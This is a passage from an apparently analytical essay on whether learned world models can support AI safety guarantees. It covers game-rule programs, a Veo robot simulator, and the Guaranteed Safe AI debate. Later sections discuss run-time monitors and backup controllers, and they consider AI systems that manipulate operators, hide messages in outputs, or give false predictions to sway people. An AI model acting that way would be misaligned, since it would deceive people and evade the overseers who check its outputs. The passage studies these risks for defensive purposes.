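Cao and Bansal prove a loose limit on how often the error exceeds the radius. With their settings for the real arm, the limit for a run of T steps is a fraction 0.45 + 17/T of the steps, and it holds with a probability of at least 75%. For a ten-second run of 150 steps, the limit is about 56%. The proof also assumes that new runs resemble the recordings used for calibration. Even a tight limit would apply to errors rather than accidents, and the errors it allows might all occur just before a failure. Cao and Bansal state that their method is reactive and gives no formal safety guarantee.

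A network estimates the current state from both the camera image and the world model's prediction. If that network can't represent a certain kind of object, the object may cause no measurable error until the robot hits it.

### Wrong but pessimistic models

A model can be wrong and still keep a robot safe, provided that it errs on the side of caution. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, work with a model that predicts a set of possible next states instead of a single one. If the set always contains the true next state, the model is a sound over-approximation, like the families of plants in robust control. They show that a weaker condition is enough. Rate the danger of each state by how soon the robot could be forced to break a safety limit, with zero for states where it can always avoid doing so. The robot remains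 safe if, for every state and action,

danger of the worst predicted next state ≥ danger of the true next state.

Suppose a robot is 2.2 metres from a ledge and the model predicts that it will slide between one and two metres towards it. Slides of 0.5 and 2.5 metres would both miss the predicted range by half a metre, but only the longer one would take the robot over the ledge. An engineer validating such a model needs to rule out only underestimates of how far the robot will slide, but must do so for every state the robot might be in and every action it might take.

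Cao and Bansal's filter is pessimistic in a more limited way than the method of Yang and colleagues, which applies the worst case at every future step. The filter considers a range of possible next states but takes their safety values from the uncorrected model. If that model is wrong about whether the robot can brake on ice, all of those values may be too high.

That caution can severely limit what a robot can do. Their robot starts in a small zone that it knows to be safe and extends it by assuming a limit on how sharply outcomes can change between similar states and actions. In the simplest simulated task, the correct limit was 1.73. The robot eventually identified everything that was truly safe when it assumed a limit of 1.73 or 1.90, but only about 1% when it assumed 2.00. In a pendulum task, doubling the initial uncertainty reduced the share it identified from about 52% to 10%. The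 robot broke no safety limit in these experiments, but it is not much use if it can confirm only 1% of its safe options.

### Testing robots in a learned simulator

Developers can also use a learned world model as a simulator, to find out what a robot would do around scissors or people's hands without putting anyone at risk. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team (2025) adapted the video generator Veo for this purpose in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*. Given an image of a scene and a series of movements, the adapted model generates the video that a two-armed robot's four cameras would record. The robot's controller reacts to this video as it would to a real one.

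The team checked the simulator against more than 1,600 trials on real robots. In the basic test, eight versions of a controller attempted five tasks in 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and people judged whether each eight-second attempt succeeded. The simulator ranked the eight versions accurately, but its predicted success rates were too low. The team then used an image editor to add unfamiliar objects, distracting toys or a coloured cloth to the scenes, and recreated those scenes in the laboratory. The simulator correctly predicted that the best controller would have the most trouble with an unfamiliar object to pick up, less with a new background and the least with the toys.

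These results justify using the simulator to choose between controllers, but not to state how often one will fail. Real trials would not easily establish that rate either, because by the 3/N rule, even 1,600 trials without a failure would rule out only failure rates above about one in 530.

The search for dangerous behaviour is more convincing, because people can confirm what it finds. In one generated scene the robot, told to grab a red block quickly, touched a person's hand. In another it closed a laptop without first removing a pair of scissors. The team reproduced both mistakes with real props. But a simulator may show no dangerous behaviour because it gets the physics wrong. Veo still has difficulty with contact between the gripper and small objects, and objects sometimes appear from nowhere.

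Wang and colleagues add that a simulator's results are weaker evidence if the simulator is not independent of the system it tests. In the basic test, the scenes resembled the training data of both the controllers and the simulator, so both could have the same gaps. Ranking only eight finished controllers also leaves little chance of selecting one that exploits the simulator's errors. If developers trained a controller inside the simulator, or picked the best of thousands, they might end up with one that succeeds only because of those errors, as Ha and Schmidhuber did.

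### Prediction and assurance

In *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, a post from the University of York, Zou (2026) argues that good prediction does not by itself justify a safety claim. A model may learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility, but to show that a vehicle is safe, engineers also need to know how the risk changes if visibility gets worse or a sensor degrades, and when the vehicle should stop. Zou thinks current world models usually don't include such assumptions and limits.

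The post reports no experiment, but the two-room task supports its argument, since that model passed its validation test and still led the planner to fail on most problems. Zou's contrast between correlation and cause is less convincing for the robot's own actions. A planning model predicts the results of the robot's possible actions, and the robot can test those predictions by acting. The robot has much less experience of changes it doesn't control, such as a failing sensor or a wet floor.

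Developers can state some of the missing limits separately, as Cao and Bansal do with a maximum radius and Yang and colleagues do with a limit on how sharply outcomes can change, and both can be tested against new data. But an engineer can't inspect a network trained on dry floors and see that it leaves out water, as they could with an equation, so somebody has to think of testing it on a wet floor.

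## Games and street maps: rules written as code against rules implicit in a network

In the online discussion of Dalrymple and colleagues' paper, a defender of their proposal used chess to argue that a model can be much easier to get right than behaviour. Chess is an easy case because its rules fit on a few pages, whereas nobody can list everything that might happen to a robot. If the claim were false even for board games, it would be hard to believe of anything more complicated.

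### The chess argument

Suppose developers want to be sure that nobody can beat their chess program in n moves or fewer. They could have people look for ways to beat it and retrain it on the games it lost, but they would still know little about strategies nobody had tried. Instead, they could train a separate network to predict what each move does to the board, test those predictions, and prove that the program can't lose within n moves under the predicted rules.

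The defender expected the proof to give a much stronger guarantee, because the rules of chess are far easier to learn than good play. A position can also be out of distribution for the player but not for the rules, since a bishop moves the same way in strange positions as in familiar ones. A run-time monitor could halt the program as soon as a real move contradicted the model.

The developers don't have to predict the opponent either, because the proof covers every legal reply. Checking every reply takes a lot of computing. With about 30 legal replies at each turn, an opponent can play its next five moves in about 24 million ways.

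The defender called chess a toy example because people can write down its rules, and conceded that learned rules might contain errors the chess program would exploit. The argument therefore depends on whether rules are easier to learn than good play and whether tests can show that the learned rules are good enough.

### A language model writes the rules

Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, had Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Pro turn the rules of ten games into Python programs. For each game, Gemini received a written description and records of five playthroughs. Its program had to list the legal moves in any position, work out the next position and determine who had won. The researchers turned the recorded moves into automatic tests and sent failures back to Gemini until the program passed them all or Gemini reached the limit of 500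 attempts. A standard search algorithm, Monte Carlo tree search, then used the program to simulate 1,000 continuations before choosing each move.

Gemini needed an average of two attempts for Connect Four, about five for a small chess variant the researchers invented, and about 17 for backgammon. The researchers checked the programs on 10,000 moves from new games, in which some players moved at random and others searched with the true rules. They also combined each program with search and played it against Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing its own moves. The table covers the seven games that end in a win, a loss or a draw, with 200 matches for each.

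| Game | New moves predicted correctly | Wins (by forfeit) | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 100% | 5 (0) | 195 | 0 |
| Connect Four | 100% | 200 (3) | 0 | 0 |
| Four in a row on a 6×6 board | 100% | 182 (0) | 1 | 17 |
| Chess variant on a 5×5 board | 100% | 200 (189) | 0 | 0 |
| Backgammon | 99.9% | 200 (200) | 0 | 0 |
| Quadranto (hidden information) | 100% | 166 (16) | 8 | 26 |
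| Hand of War (hidden information) | 98.1% | 68 (16) | 14 | 118 |

Many of the wins are weak evidence because they were forfeits. Neither side could see a list of legal moves, and Gemini forfeited all 200 backgammon games, mostly or entirely by failing to make a legal move in time. Connect Four and the 6×6 game are better evidence, because the search won 382 of those 400 matches with only three forfeits.

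The researchers also trained networks by trial and error in games run by the rules Gemini had written, for 10 million moves against an opponent that played at random. In Connect Four, search using the same rules beat the trained network in all 200 games. A better training opponent would have helped the network, but Gemini had needed only two attempts to write the rules correctly.

Gemini failed to write accurate rules for gin rummy. It used all 500 attempts, and its program predicted only 75% or 79% of new moves correctly (the paper gives both figures). Lehrach and colleagues blame the game's scoring, which has several stages that depend on one another. The program forfeited 94% of its games against a search that used the true rules. It still beat Gemini, because Gemini forfeited nearly all of their games.

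Programs with highly accurate rules did not always play as well as those with the true rules. Lehrach and colleagues describe the written rules as a match for the true ones in all five games without hidden information, but their detailed results show that the backgammon program won only 15 of 200 games against a search that used the true rules. If the program's rules caused this result, they contained a serious error despite being 99.9% accurate.

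### Stronger models and games without a rulebook

Preventing illegal moves doesn't require a full set of rules. In *AutoHarness*, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash write only a program that checks whether a move is legal. In tests on 145 games, the programs reached 100% legal moves, typically after about 15 rounds of revision. During play, the rate fell to 96.6% in one puzzle, either because the program let illegal moves through or because the model kept proposing moves that the program rejected. With these programs, Flash won 56% of its two-player games against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and lost 38%.

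Lou and colleagues call writing the full rules "unnecessarily onerous" for complex games in which a simple strategy works. For 16 one-player games, they had the model write the whole player as code, with no separate model of the game. These players scored 0.87 out of 1 on average, slightly more than the much larger GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort (0.84). This counts against the idea that good play is always harder to get than a full set of rules. But writing a player took about 89 rounds on average, six times as many as writing a legality check. The two averages cover different sets of games.

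GPT-5.2 at high effort made almost no illegal moves in those games, so many of the forfeits in the 2025 experiment probably happened because the model was older and weaker.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive puzzle games whose rules and goals players have to discover by acting. In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, Rodionov (2026) had an AI agent write its best guess at the rules as a program, check that the program reproduced everything seen so far, and plan with it. A run-time monitor stopped the agent from continuing a plan at the program's first wrong prediction. With GPT-5.5, the agent solved 15 of the 25 public games.

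A later comparison, *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026), separated the parts of this method. An agent gets the maximum score of 100 if it completes every level at least as efficiently as people.

| What the agent had to maintain | GPT-5.5, high effort | GPT-5.5, extra-high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Notes in words | 58.9 | 72.5 |
| Notes and a program | 51.2 | 69.7 |
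| The same, with prompts to simplify the program | 58.4 | 73.1 |
| The same, with tests against past observations | 65.6 | 74.8 |

Writing the rules as code did not help by itself. Agents that also tested the code did best, though they received ready-made templates and tools as well, so testing may not deserve all the credit. With the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort, the agent that kept only notes completed all 183 levels, as did the one that tested its code, and at less than a third of the cost. (OpenAI released this model after the games became public, so it may have met some of them in training.)

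Explicit rules therefore seem to matter less for getting high scores as models improve, but they still matter for guarantees, because a proof needs a precise model. Rodionov notes, though, that a program that reproduces every past observation may still be wrong about new situations.

### A rule that the tests never reach

In chess, if a pawn advances two squares and lands beside an enemy pawn, the enemy pawn may capture it as though it had advanced only one, but only on the next move. Suppose a language model writes the rules of chess as a program but leaves out this capture, called en passant, which occurs in one recorded game in 50. The chance that 40 recorded games contain no example is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%, and for five games it is about 90%. Without an example, the faulty program passes every test. Even with thousands of games, testers who looked only at the average might not worry,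 because at 80 moves a game the program would get only one move in 4,000 wrong and score 99.975%.

If the model leaves out a capture that the real opponent can make, a proof that the chess program can't lose within five moves could be worthless. Giving the opponent an extra, illegal capture would be a safer mistake, because the model would still be a sound over-approximation of the opponent's legal moves.

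Someone who knows chess could find the omission by looking at what the program stores, without any recorded games. Whether en passant is legal depends on the previous move, so a program that stores only the pieces' positions and whose turn it is can't get the rule right, whatever the rest of its code does.

In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Aguilar Martín (2026) measured how much harm such an omission can do. The experiment added one rule to Lehrach and colleagues' 5×5 chess variant: if the game reaches 100 turns, the player with more pieces wins. This rule produced a winner in only 2.5% of games between random players but decided about half of the games between competent ones. The chance that it produces no winner in 40 random games is (1 − 0.025)⁴⁰, or about 36%.

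GPT-5.4 mini wrote the rules 20 times from a description that left out the added rule. Nine of the programs passed every test, and in each case none of the recorded games happened to be decided by that rule. A player that searched with these programs scored 35% against an opponent with the true rules (counting draws as half), when an equal match would give about 50%. Some of the gap may come from other flaws, since a hand-written program that lacked only this rule scored 40%. That program agreed with the true rules on at least 98% of the positions that came up in its search. The remaining positions included the ones that decided games, and competent play reaches those much more often than random play does.

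This is a problem for the statistical part of the chess argument. The defender suggested bounding the share of positions in which the model is wrong, but even if that share is small, the model can still fail often if good play leads to those positions. Testing on games between competent players helps more than adding random games. It would take about 117 random games to have a 95% chance of seeing the added rule, but if the rule decides half of all competent games, five competent games would give about a 97% chance of seeing it. In another game, which Aguilar Martín designed to expose this problem, a program made no errors in 8,156 checks on random play and then lost every match. Replacing one of the 2,000 random games with a game by a competent player revealed the fault.

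Aguilar Martín gave GPT-5.4 and its smaller version 54 real examples and up to 12 rounds of revision. The examples showed that the program was missing a rule, but neither model worked out what it was. When the description included the rule, the smaller model coded it correctly at the first attempt. Better models or a different set-up might succeed from examples, since each condition had only one run and Rodionov's agents did discover unwritten rules. Aguilar Martín checked whether each program contained the rule by reading its code, because forty matches were too few to tell from the results alone.

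Very small games can be tested without sampling. Aguilar Martín checked a tic-tac-toe program against the true rules in all 5,478 positions that can arise and found no errors that could affect play. Chess has far too many positions for this, so testers have to sample them, read the code, or do both.

### A street map inside a network

A network trained only to predict the next move has no code for a tester to read. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained such networks to predict the next turn of a taxi route through Manhattan from the origin, the destination and the turns so far. The most accurate network learned from random routes, and 99% of its turns were legal.

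Vafa and colleagues then reconstructed the street map implied by the network's directions and found streets with physically impossible orientations. Occasional random errors could not explain this, because when the researchers added such errors to correct routes at the same rate, the reconstructed map was much closer to the real one. Forcing the taxi away from its destination three-quarters of the time also made the directions much worse. The researchers concluded that the network was very far from having recovered the true map.

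Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the network's internal activity and found that it did contain an accurate map. Each of 4,516 intersections had its own pattern of activity. For 99.6% of the intersections tested, the researchers could use these patterns to detect the taxi's presence at least 90% of the time. The patterns also encoded the exact set of legal turns for 99.4% of intersections. When the researchers replaced one intersection's pattern with another's, the network usually chose its next turn as if the taxi had moved to the other intersection, so it was using the map.

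The directions failed because the network stopped representing the taxi's position correctly. Its patterns for different intersections overlap, and the one for the true position weakens late in a long ride when the taxi is still far from its destination. A pattern for the wrong intersection can then take over, and a turn that is legal there may be illegal at the taxi's real position. Such situations made up 0.1% of rides like those in training but 5.4% of the longer test rides. The network made an illegal turn in about a quarter of rides with forced detours. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the pattern for the true position, the share of rides with detours that reached their destination rose from 63% to 72%.

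This finding corrects the earlier conclusion about the map, but it doesn't make the network more reliable. It also shows how hard an implicit model is to validate. The network's behaviour made a good map look incoherent, and Beckmann and colleagues needed the true map to find the one inside the network, because they had to match each pattern to a known intersection. Even a perfect map would not have been enough for reliable navigation, since the network also had to keep track of the taxi's position. An ordinary navigation program stores the map as a table of streets and looks up the new position after each turn, so its developers can check the table separately from the few lines of code that update the position.

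*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar gap between prediction and structure in a network that predicted planetary orbits accurately. The researchers tested how the network extrapolated from a small amount of information to the forces on the planets. The formula that best fitted its answers was nonsensical and did not match Newton's law of gravity. Orbits can be predicted without Newton's law, since Kepler described them as ellipses decades before Newton explained them. The law matters for new problems, such as a spacecraft firing its engine. Networks in the study that did better on this kind of test also did better when retrained for new tasks that depend on the underlying laws.

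The taxi study is a reason for caution in interpreting the orbit test. The test shows that the network did not rely on Newton's law when it extrapolated, but something close to the law could still be present in its internal activity.

### Rules that are short, fixed and fully observed

For chess and similar games, the defender is largely right. A language model can write the rules in a few attempts, and people can check them against a rulebook and recorded games. Open environments, such as a city street or a hospital, usually lack all three features that make this possible.

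The rules of street traffic are long, and the 2025 system could not handle even gin rummy's, which fill only a few pages. More importantly, nobody has a complete rulebook for a street. A chess player would notice that a chess program lacked en passant, but someone reading a traffic program can check only for the things they have thought of.

The rules of a street network can also change, unlike those of chess. A correct map of Manhattan becomes wrong when a street closes, and tests against old records would then confirm rules that no longer apply.

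Much of an open environment is also hidden. In chess, both players see the whole board, so each recorded move is a complete test of what that move does. Lehrach and colleagues removed the hidden information from their recordings of card and bargaining games, so the tests could check only whether a program reproduced what one player had seen. In the bargaining game, the share of new situations in which the program could reconstruct a possible course of play fell from 100% to 67%. On a street, hidden information is not revealed afterwards, so a recording can show that a pedestrian stopped at the kerb but not whether they had seen the car.

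A sound over-approximation includes every behavior that could occur. This is practical in chess, where the list of legal replies is short, but if a car had to allow for everything people might do on a street, it could hardly move.

Parts of an open environment can still meet the conditions. A company's rule about who may approve a payment is short, stays the same until someone changes it, and refers only to facts in the company's records. An engineer could write that rule as code and prove that an AI system never breaks it, even though nobody could write down the rules of the company's market.

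## Guaranteed Safe AI: the proposal, the objection and the replies

Dalrymple and colleagues propose Guaranteed Safe AI, an approach that would extend safety proofs from closed settings, such as board games, to AI systems that work in hospitals, laboratories and power grids and may be more capable than people. Because the approach has few working examples so far, critics and supporters have argued mostly about hypothetical ones, especially a machine that synthesizes DNA.

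### A gate between the AI system and the world

The proposal combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The verifier proves that an output meets the specification in the model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. Only outputs that the verifier approves can take effect.

The AI system can remain a black box. In his 2024 talk, Hatfield-Dodds complained that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools. Supporters of the proposal largely agree, but the verifier doesn't have to analyse the parameters. If the AI system proposes a schedule for a power grid, the verifier checks the schedule.

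Without a world model, a proof can cover only the relation between a system's inputs and outputs. A developer could prove, for example, that a medical AI system never recommends more than 40 milligrams of a drug. To prove that a recommendation won't harm the patient, she would need a model of what the drug does in the body. Dalrymple and colleagues require the model to cover every future effect of the system that is relevant to the specification, and to over-approximate those effects where feasible. Most of the criticism concerns this requirement.

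Proponents also expect the work to decrease over time. Developers have to repeat a thorough set of tests for every new AI system, but they could reuse a good specification. They could also reuse a world model, as long as the new system acts under the conditions for which people validated the model. A more capable system may act outside those conditions, because it may find actions that nobody considered during validation.

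### Six levels of world model

The proposal's scale of world models runs from 0 to 5. The last column of the table lists what people would still have to check at each level.

| Level | World model | What people must check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, with assumptions implicit in the training data | The behaviour of the whole system |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Its predictions |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models | Its predictions, and whether it takes scientists' own models seriously enough |
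| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Each written assumption |
| 4 | Models formally proved to follow from the laws of physics | The laws, and the description of the situation |
| 5 | None, because the specification holds in every possible world | The system and the specification |

Levels 0 and 5 both lack a world model, but a level 5 proof needs no assumptions about the world. Such a proof could show that a program never sends more than one message a minute, but not that its messages never mislead anyone. Developers can also mix levels, with stronger models for sensors than for social effects.

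At level 4, physicists have tested the laws so thoroughly that there would be little reason to doubt the theory. However, Dalrymple and colleagues expect this level to require an immense amount of computation, and somebody would still have to describe the actual machines and people the laws apply to. At level 2, comparison with scientists' models can show that the generator rejects a known theory, but not that it omits a hazard no scientist has described.

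### Listing the threats instead

Hatfield-Dodds maintains a software-testing library with about a million users, and he values formal verification as one method among several. Even with a proof, he would still need to be convinced that the model matches the world. He would therefore prefer that developers do threat modelling directly, by listing what could go wrong and asking why each would or wouldn't be a problem.

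Threat modelling takes less work, and developers can start without a formal language. But its answers are also claims about the world. An engineer who writes that intruders can't reach the control room because the door locks makes the same kind of assumption as one who puts the door in a formal model. A proof adds assurance that no combination of the modelled events leads to harm. That assurance is valuable when people can list the events but can't work through all the combinations, as with the messages that might reach a helicopter's computer. The proof adds much less when people aren't sure the list is right.

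### Laws and starting conditions

Andrew Dickson made a longer case against the proposal in 2024. He argued that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while physics, chemistry and biology lack complete sets of rules, and that nobody could measure the starting conditions even if the rules were complete. One of his examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to check the landing software, but not the landing itself. Dickson cites figures that about half of Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. If so, perfect software would cut the failure rate from 50% to 40%. The example therefore doesn't support the claim that there is no gain, but it does show that verified software wouldn't guarantee a successful mission.

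Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the proposal, replied that physicists already know the fundamental laws behind everything in ordinary experience. He added that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones whose safety is provable.

He is probably right about the laws, but they help less than he suggests. Another participant pointed out that someone who knew only particle physics could not work out how water freezes under pressure. Engineers rely on measurements of ice, steel or concrete, and add safety margins for effects they can't model. Designing for proof is the stronger part of his reply, and it worked for the seL4 microkernel. But many of the feared harms involve the human body, which nobody designed.

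On starting conditions, Dickson cites a project in which Google researchers mapped about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would take 1.4 million petabytes. Nora Ammann, another co-author, replies that only exact predictions need complete data. The owner of the holiday cottage doesn't need the temperature of every brick to show that the pipes won't freeze.

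Ammann also mentions a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The contact between the ball and the soft rubber was the hardest part to model, and the developers approximated it with three extra springs. The robot beat most human opponents, but Ammann acknowledges that nobody has certified a limit on the approximation's error. A crude model can therefore be good enough to win most points, but a safety guarantee would have to meet a higher standard.

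### Uncertainty, visible assumptions and dangerous plans

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the objection that the world is too complex to model. They reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, which the verifier takes into account. Suppose a verifier gives 99% weight to models in which a plan causes an explosion with a probability of one in a million, and 1% to a model in which the probability is 10%. The combined risk is about one in 1,000, so the verifier rejects the plan if the specification allows a risk of only one in a million.

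This improves on a proof from the favoured models alone, which would ignore the other 1%. But the calculation includes only the rival models that a person or program has proposed, so it can't allow for gravel that nobody suspects.

Proponents of Guaranteed Safe AI reply that every safety method makes assumptions and that a model makes them visible. This doesn't count against threat modelling, because a written list of threats makes them visible too. Ammann adds that it isn't clear that the approach needs more assumptions, or more contentious ones, than other approaches do. But the number of assumptions matters less than how hard it is to check the most doubtful one.

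Their remaining, more ambitious argument is that the most worrying scenarios involve AI systems that can reliably carry out complicated plans, and that such systems could exist only if the world were predictable enough to model. This argument is weaker than it seems, because the AI system's way of predicting results might be as hard to read as the street map inside the taxi network, which would still leave people without an explicit model. Causing harm can also take much less knowledge than preventing it. A saboteur who wants to flood a valley needs to know only that opening a certain dam will do it, while someone who has to prove that the valley will stay dry must consider every dam and every storm. And a harmful plan doesn't have to be reliable, since an AI system that failed nine times out of ten could still do great damage when it succeeded.

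### Accurate without being exact

Ammann's main answer to critics is sound over-approximation, in which a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a model that implies only that a system's temperature will stay below 50 degrees is correct whether the temperature turns out to be 20 degrees or 49. A model can also leave a quantity completely open, without even assigning probabilities to its values, and the proof must then hold for all of them.

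The drawback is that the verifier rejects some safe actions. Suppose an AI system manages a server room that is at 20 °C and must not exceed 50 °C. Each extra rack of servers adds about 1.5 degrees, but the engineers can prove only that it adds at most 3. The verifier will approve only 10 more racks, although the room could take about 20. If the engineers could prove only that a rack adds at most 35 degrees, the verifier would approve none.

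For decades, robust control has used over-approximations that are both sound and useful, so Hatfield-Dodds was too sweeping in calling it "risible" to claim that anyone could build them. For powerful AI systems in open surroundings, though, supporters have so far only sketched examples. Ammann herself limits the approach to fields with a solid scientific basis, such as electrical grids and supply chains. She doesn't think it suits chatbots, or problems that depend on what individual people do.

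### Three ways to guard a DNA synthesizer

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) argued that building AI systems that provably meet their requirements is the only path that guarantees safe control of human-level AI. According to Hatfield-Dodds, it also proposed that DNA synthesizers, which build DNA to order and might be used to make a dangerous virus, should have to prove that their products are safe for humans. He said this would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. For comparison, Dickson cites a leading simulation from 2022 that covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a virus may take years to show all its effects.

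Omohundro replied that a biosafety board would approve a list of safe sequences, and that the proof would show only that nobody, including a rogue AI system, could make the machine produce anything else. He said that he and Tegmark had never proposed predicting which sequences are harmful.

However, the critics had some reason for their reading. Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Omohundro, describe an AI system that would use a model of how molecular structure relates to disease to verify that a given sequence's risk of harmful use is below a set limit. Elsewhere they mention the easier goal of a synthesizer that provably can't make certain pathogens.

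Ammann suggests another design. To show that a virus can't infect people, she would compare every protein it encodes with every protein on the surface of human cells, and block the sequence if any pair might let the virus in.

| Design | What the proof must model | Useful work it would block |
|---|---|---|
| Predict harm to people | The body's response, perhaps over years | Little, if the predictions were accurate |
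| Block whatever might enter human cells | Contact between proteins | Some gene therapies and many drugs |
| Allow only an approved list | The machine and attempts to tamper with it | Every new sequence until the board approves it |

An approved list moves the burden from the machine to the board and makes it lighter. The board can take its time and leave out anything it is unsure about, and the proof has to model only a machine that engineers can design for the purpose. But there are about 10⁶⁰ possible sequences of just 100 letters, so nearly everything a researcher might invent would be off the list. The board would also have to consider what approved pieces could do in combination.

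Ammann's design is sound only for viruses that infect people, but a sequence could also encode a toxin or a virus that attacks crops. To block fewer useful drugs, she would permit a risky fragment once scientists had an antibody against it. The guarantee would then depend on whether hospitals could produce and deliver the antibody in time, so it would require a model of the health system as well as of proteins. She describes the whole scheme as too hard for current capabilities.

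*On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (Young, 2025) uses information theory to argue that any specification of an ambiguous concept such as "harm" must be incomplete, and favours limits that hardware enforces physically. An approved list fits this advice fairly well, because checking whether a sequence is on it requires no interpretation. Such a list wouldn't satisfy Hatfield-Dodds, who regards safety as a property of a whole system, including the people around it. He challenged supporters to write a world model and a specification for a biology laboratory that would block unsafe outcomes without blocking the research of Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who studies how to spread engineered genes through wild populations.

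### People as part of the model

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both readable and highly accurate. They suggest specifying a set of possible behaviours for each person and proving that the system is safe under all of them. This works when the system can tolerate whatever people do. For example, the designers of a lift can assume that passengers may press any buttons in any order, and still prove that the doors never open between floors.

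Manipulation is harder to cover in this way. If the set contains every possible reaction to a message, it includes an operator reading a harmless report and then doing something disastrous, so the verifier can't approve any message. If the set is smaller, somebody has to justify leaving out each reaction, even though the AI system may understand people better than its designers do.

Ammann says the approach is meant for AI systems that might be unsafe to talk to because they can exploit human psychology. A critic asked her how anyone would build a sound over-approximation of human psychology, or write a specification that forbids exploiting it. Nobody in the discussion gave a direct answer.

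She does describe a way around the problem for some tasks, which is to verify that a solution is both correct and unique. An AI system that must list a number's prime factors in increasing order can only give the right answer or refuse, so it has almost no room to hide a message, and no model of psychology is needed. The critic had anticipated this too, and asked what fraction of economically valuable work has only one correct answer. Writing a report and most design work have many acceptable answers.

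### A bet on a mechanical lock

Supporters and critics have agreed on at least one physical test. *Provably Safe AI* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024) suggests projects that would advance the approach, including a mechanical lock that provably can't be picked. Hatfield-Dodds, who had declined to co-author the original proposal, offered to bet that nobody would succeed. A supporter staked $1,000 against his $10,000.

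Hatfield-Dodds wins if nobody has produced a verified design and at least three copies of the lock by the end of 2026, or if someone later picks the lock. The supporter wins if experts have made credible attempts to pick it by the end of 2027 and failed. The design must be public and allow for at least a thousand different keys.

A lock should be a favourable case, since it is small and people design every part of it. But one participant said much of the difficulty is in defining what counts as picking, because any definition will have holes that nobody anticipated. The proof would cover only the tools and movements in the model, and a locksmith could use others.

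### Monitoring with a backup controller

Dalrymple and colleagues also want a run-time monitor that can fall back on a trustworthy backup system. Switching the AI system off may be dangerous, for example in a moving car, so the backup must be able to bring the situation to a safe state. In their driving example, the backup offers weaker guarantees than the main system but also relies on weaker assumptions about the road.

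Ammann describes one such design, the black-box simplex architecture. Before the AI controller acts, a program checks whether the backup could still recover the situation two steps later. If it could, the AI controller proceeds, and otherwise the backup takes over immediately. The engineers can therefore validate a much smaller model, one that covers where the system could be in two steps and what the backup can do from there, without predicting what the AI controller will do over the next hour. If that model overestimates how well a car brakes on ice, for example, the backup will take over too late.

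Hatfield-Dodds called monitoring pointless for anyone who believed in the guarantee. His complaint is strongest against the name "guaranteed safe". A researcher who works on the approach conceded that the name is a misnomer if the method is only one layer of protection among several.

Monitoring helps least when harm is irreversible, and those are the cases people worry about most. A backup controller can stop a car, but it can't recall a released virus or make an operator forget an argument the AI system has already made. In such cases, the world model has to be right before the system acts.

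### ARIA's change of direction

ARIA, the British research agency, set up its Safeguarded AI programme to develop these methods. In early 2024, the plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build support for allowing powerful AI to operate only behind a verified gatekeeper.

The programme changed direction in November 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), programme director David Dalrymple explained that ARIA had cancelled a competition to fund a team that would develop specialized machine learning for the programme. General-purpose AI models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the needed abilities.

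The programme's new thesis followed in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann reports that £18 million originally meant for machine learning went to tools for modelling and verification. She says the direction also changed because timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme therefore concentrates on making society more resilient, and its applications start with cybersecurity. AI is making cyberattacks more dangerous, and the HACMS vehicles had already shown that verified software can withstand skilled attackers. Dalrymple also mentioned that results come faster in information technology. His leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

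The change is not evidence for the relocation objection, because none of these reasons is that objection and ARIA did not say that world models had proved impossible to validate. But it does mean that the programme's first results will come from the field where models are easiest to validate, and will reveal little about models that are harder to validate. According to the thesis, ARIA plans to move into energy, transport and medical devices as the tools mature, but the programme is due to end in 2027.

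Ammann writes that as proofs scale up, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people then need to audit carefully. Proofs are getting easier to produce. *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) reports that the success rate of automatic verification rose from 68% to 96% in one year. When AI systems had to write both a program and its proof, they succeeded 82% of the time in the programming language Dafny and 27% in Lean. Checking the proofs takes only about 300 lines of Python.

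ARIA is funding tools that help people audit specifications and assumptions by raising edge cases, counterexamples and hidden premises. These tools can reveal that a heating model omits wind, but somebody still has to measure how much air leaks through the walls. The thesis also leaves open the question Dickson had raised of how an outsider can know that a proof describes the machine in front of them rather than another one. Ammann had earlier suggested cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware for this.

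For scientific models, such as climate and epidemic models, the thesis suggests "shifting the verification target from correctness to consistency". This is close to Smith's 1985 proposal that proofs about programs be called proofs of relative consistency.

### A learned predictor with no stake in the outcome

When an environment is too complicated for people to model by hand, developers can train a model instead. However, a highly capable model might give false predictions to influence what people do. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) tries to show that suitable training makes this unlikely. Bengio also co-wrote the 2024 proposal, which placed an earlier version of the idea at level 2.

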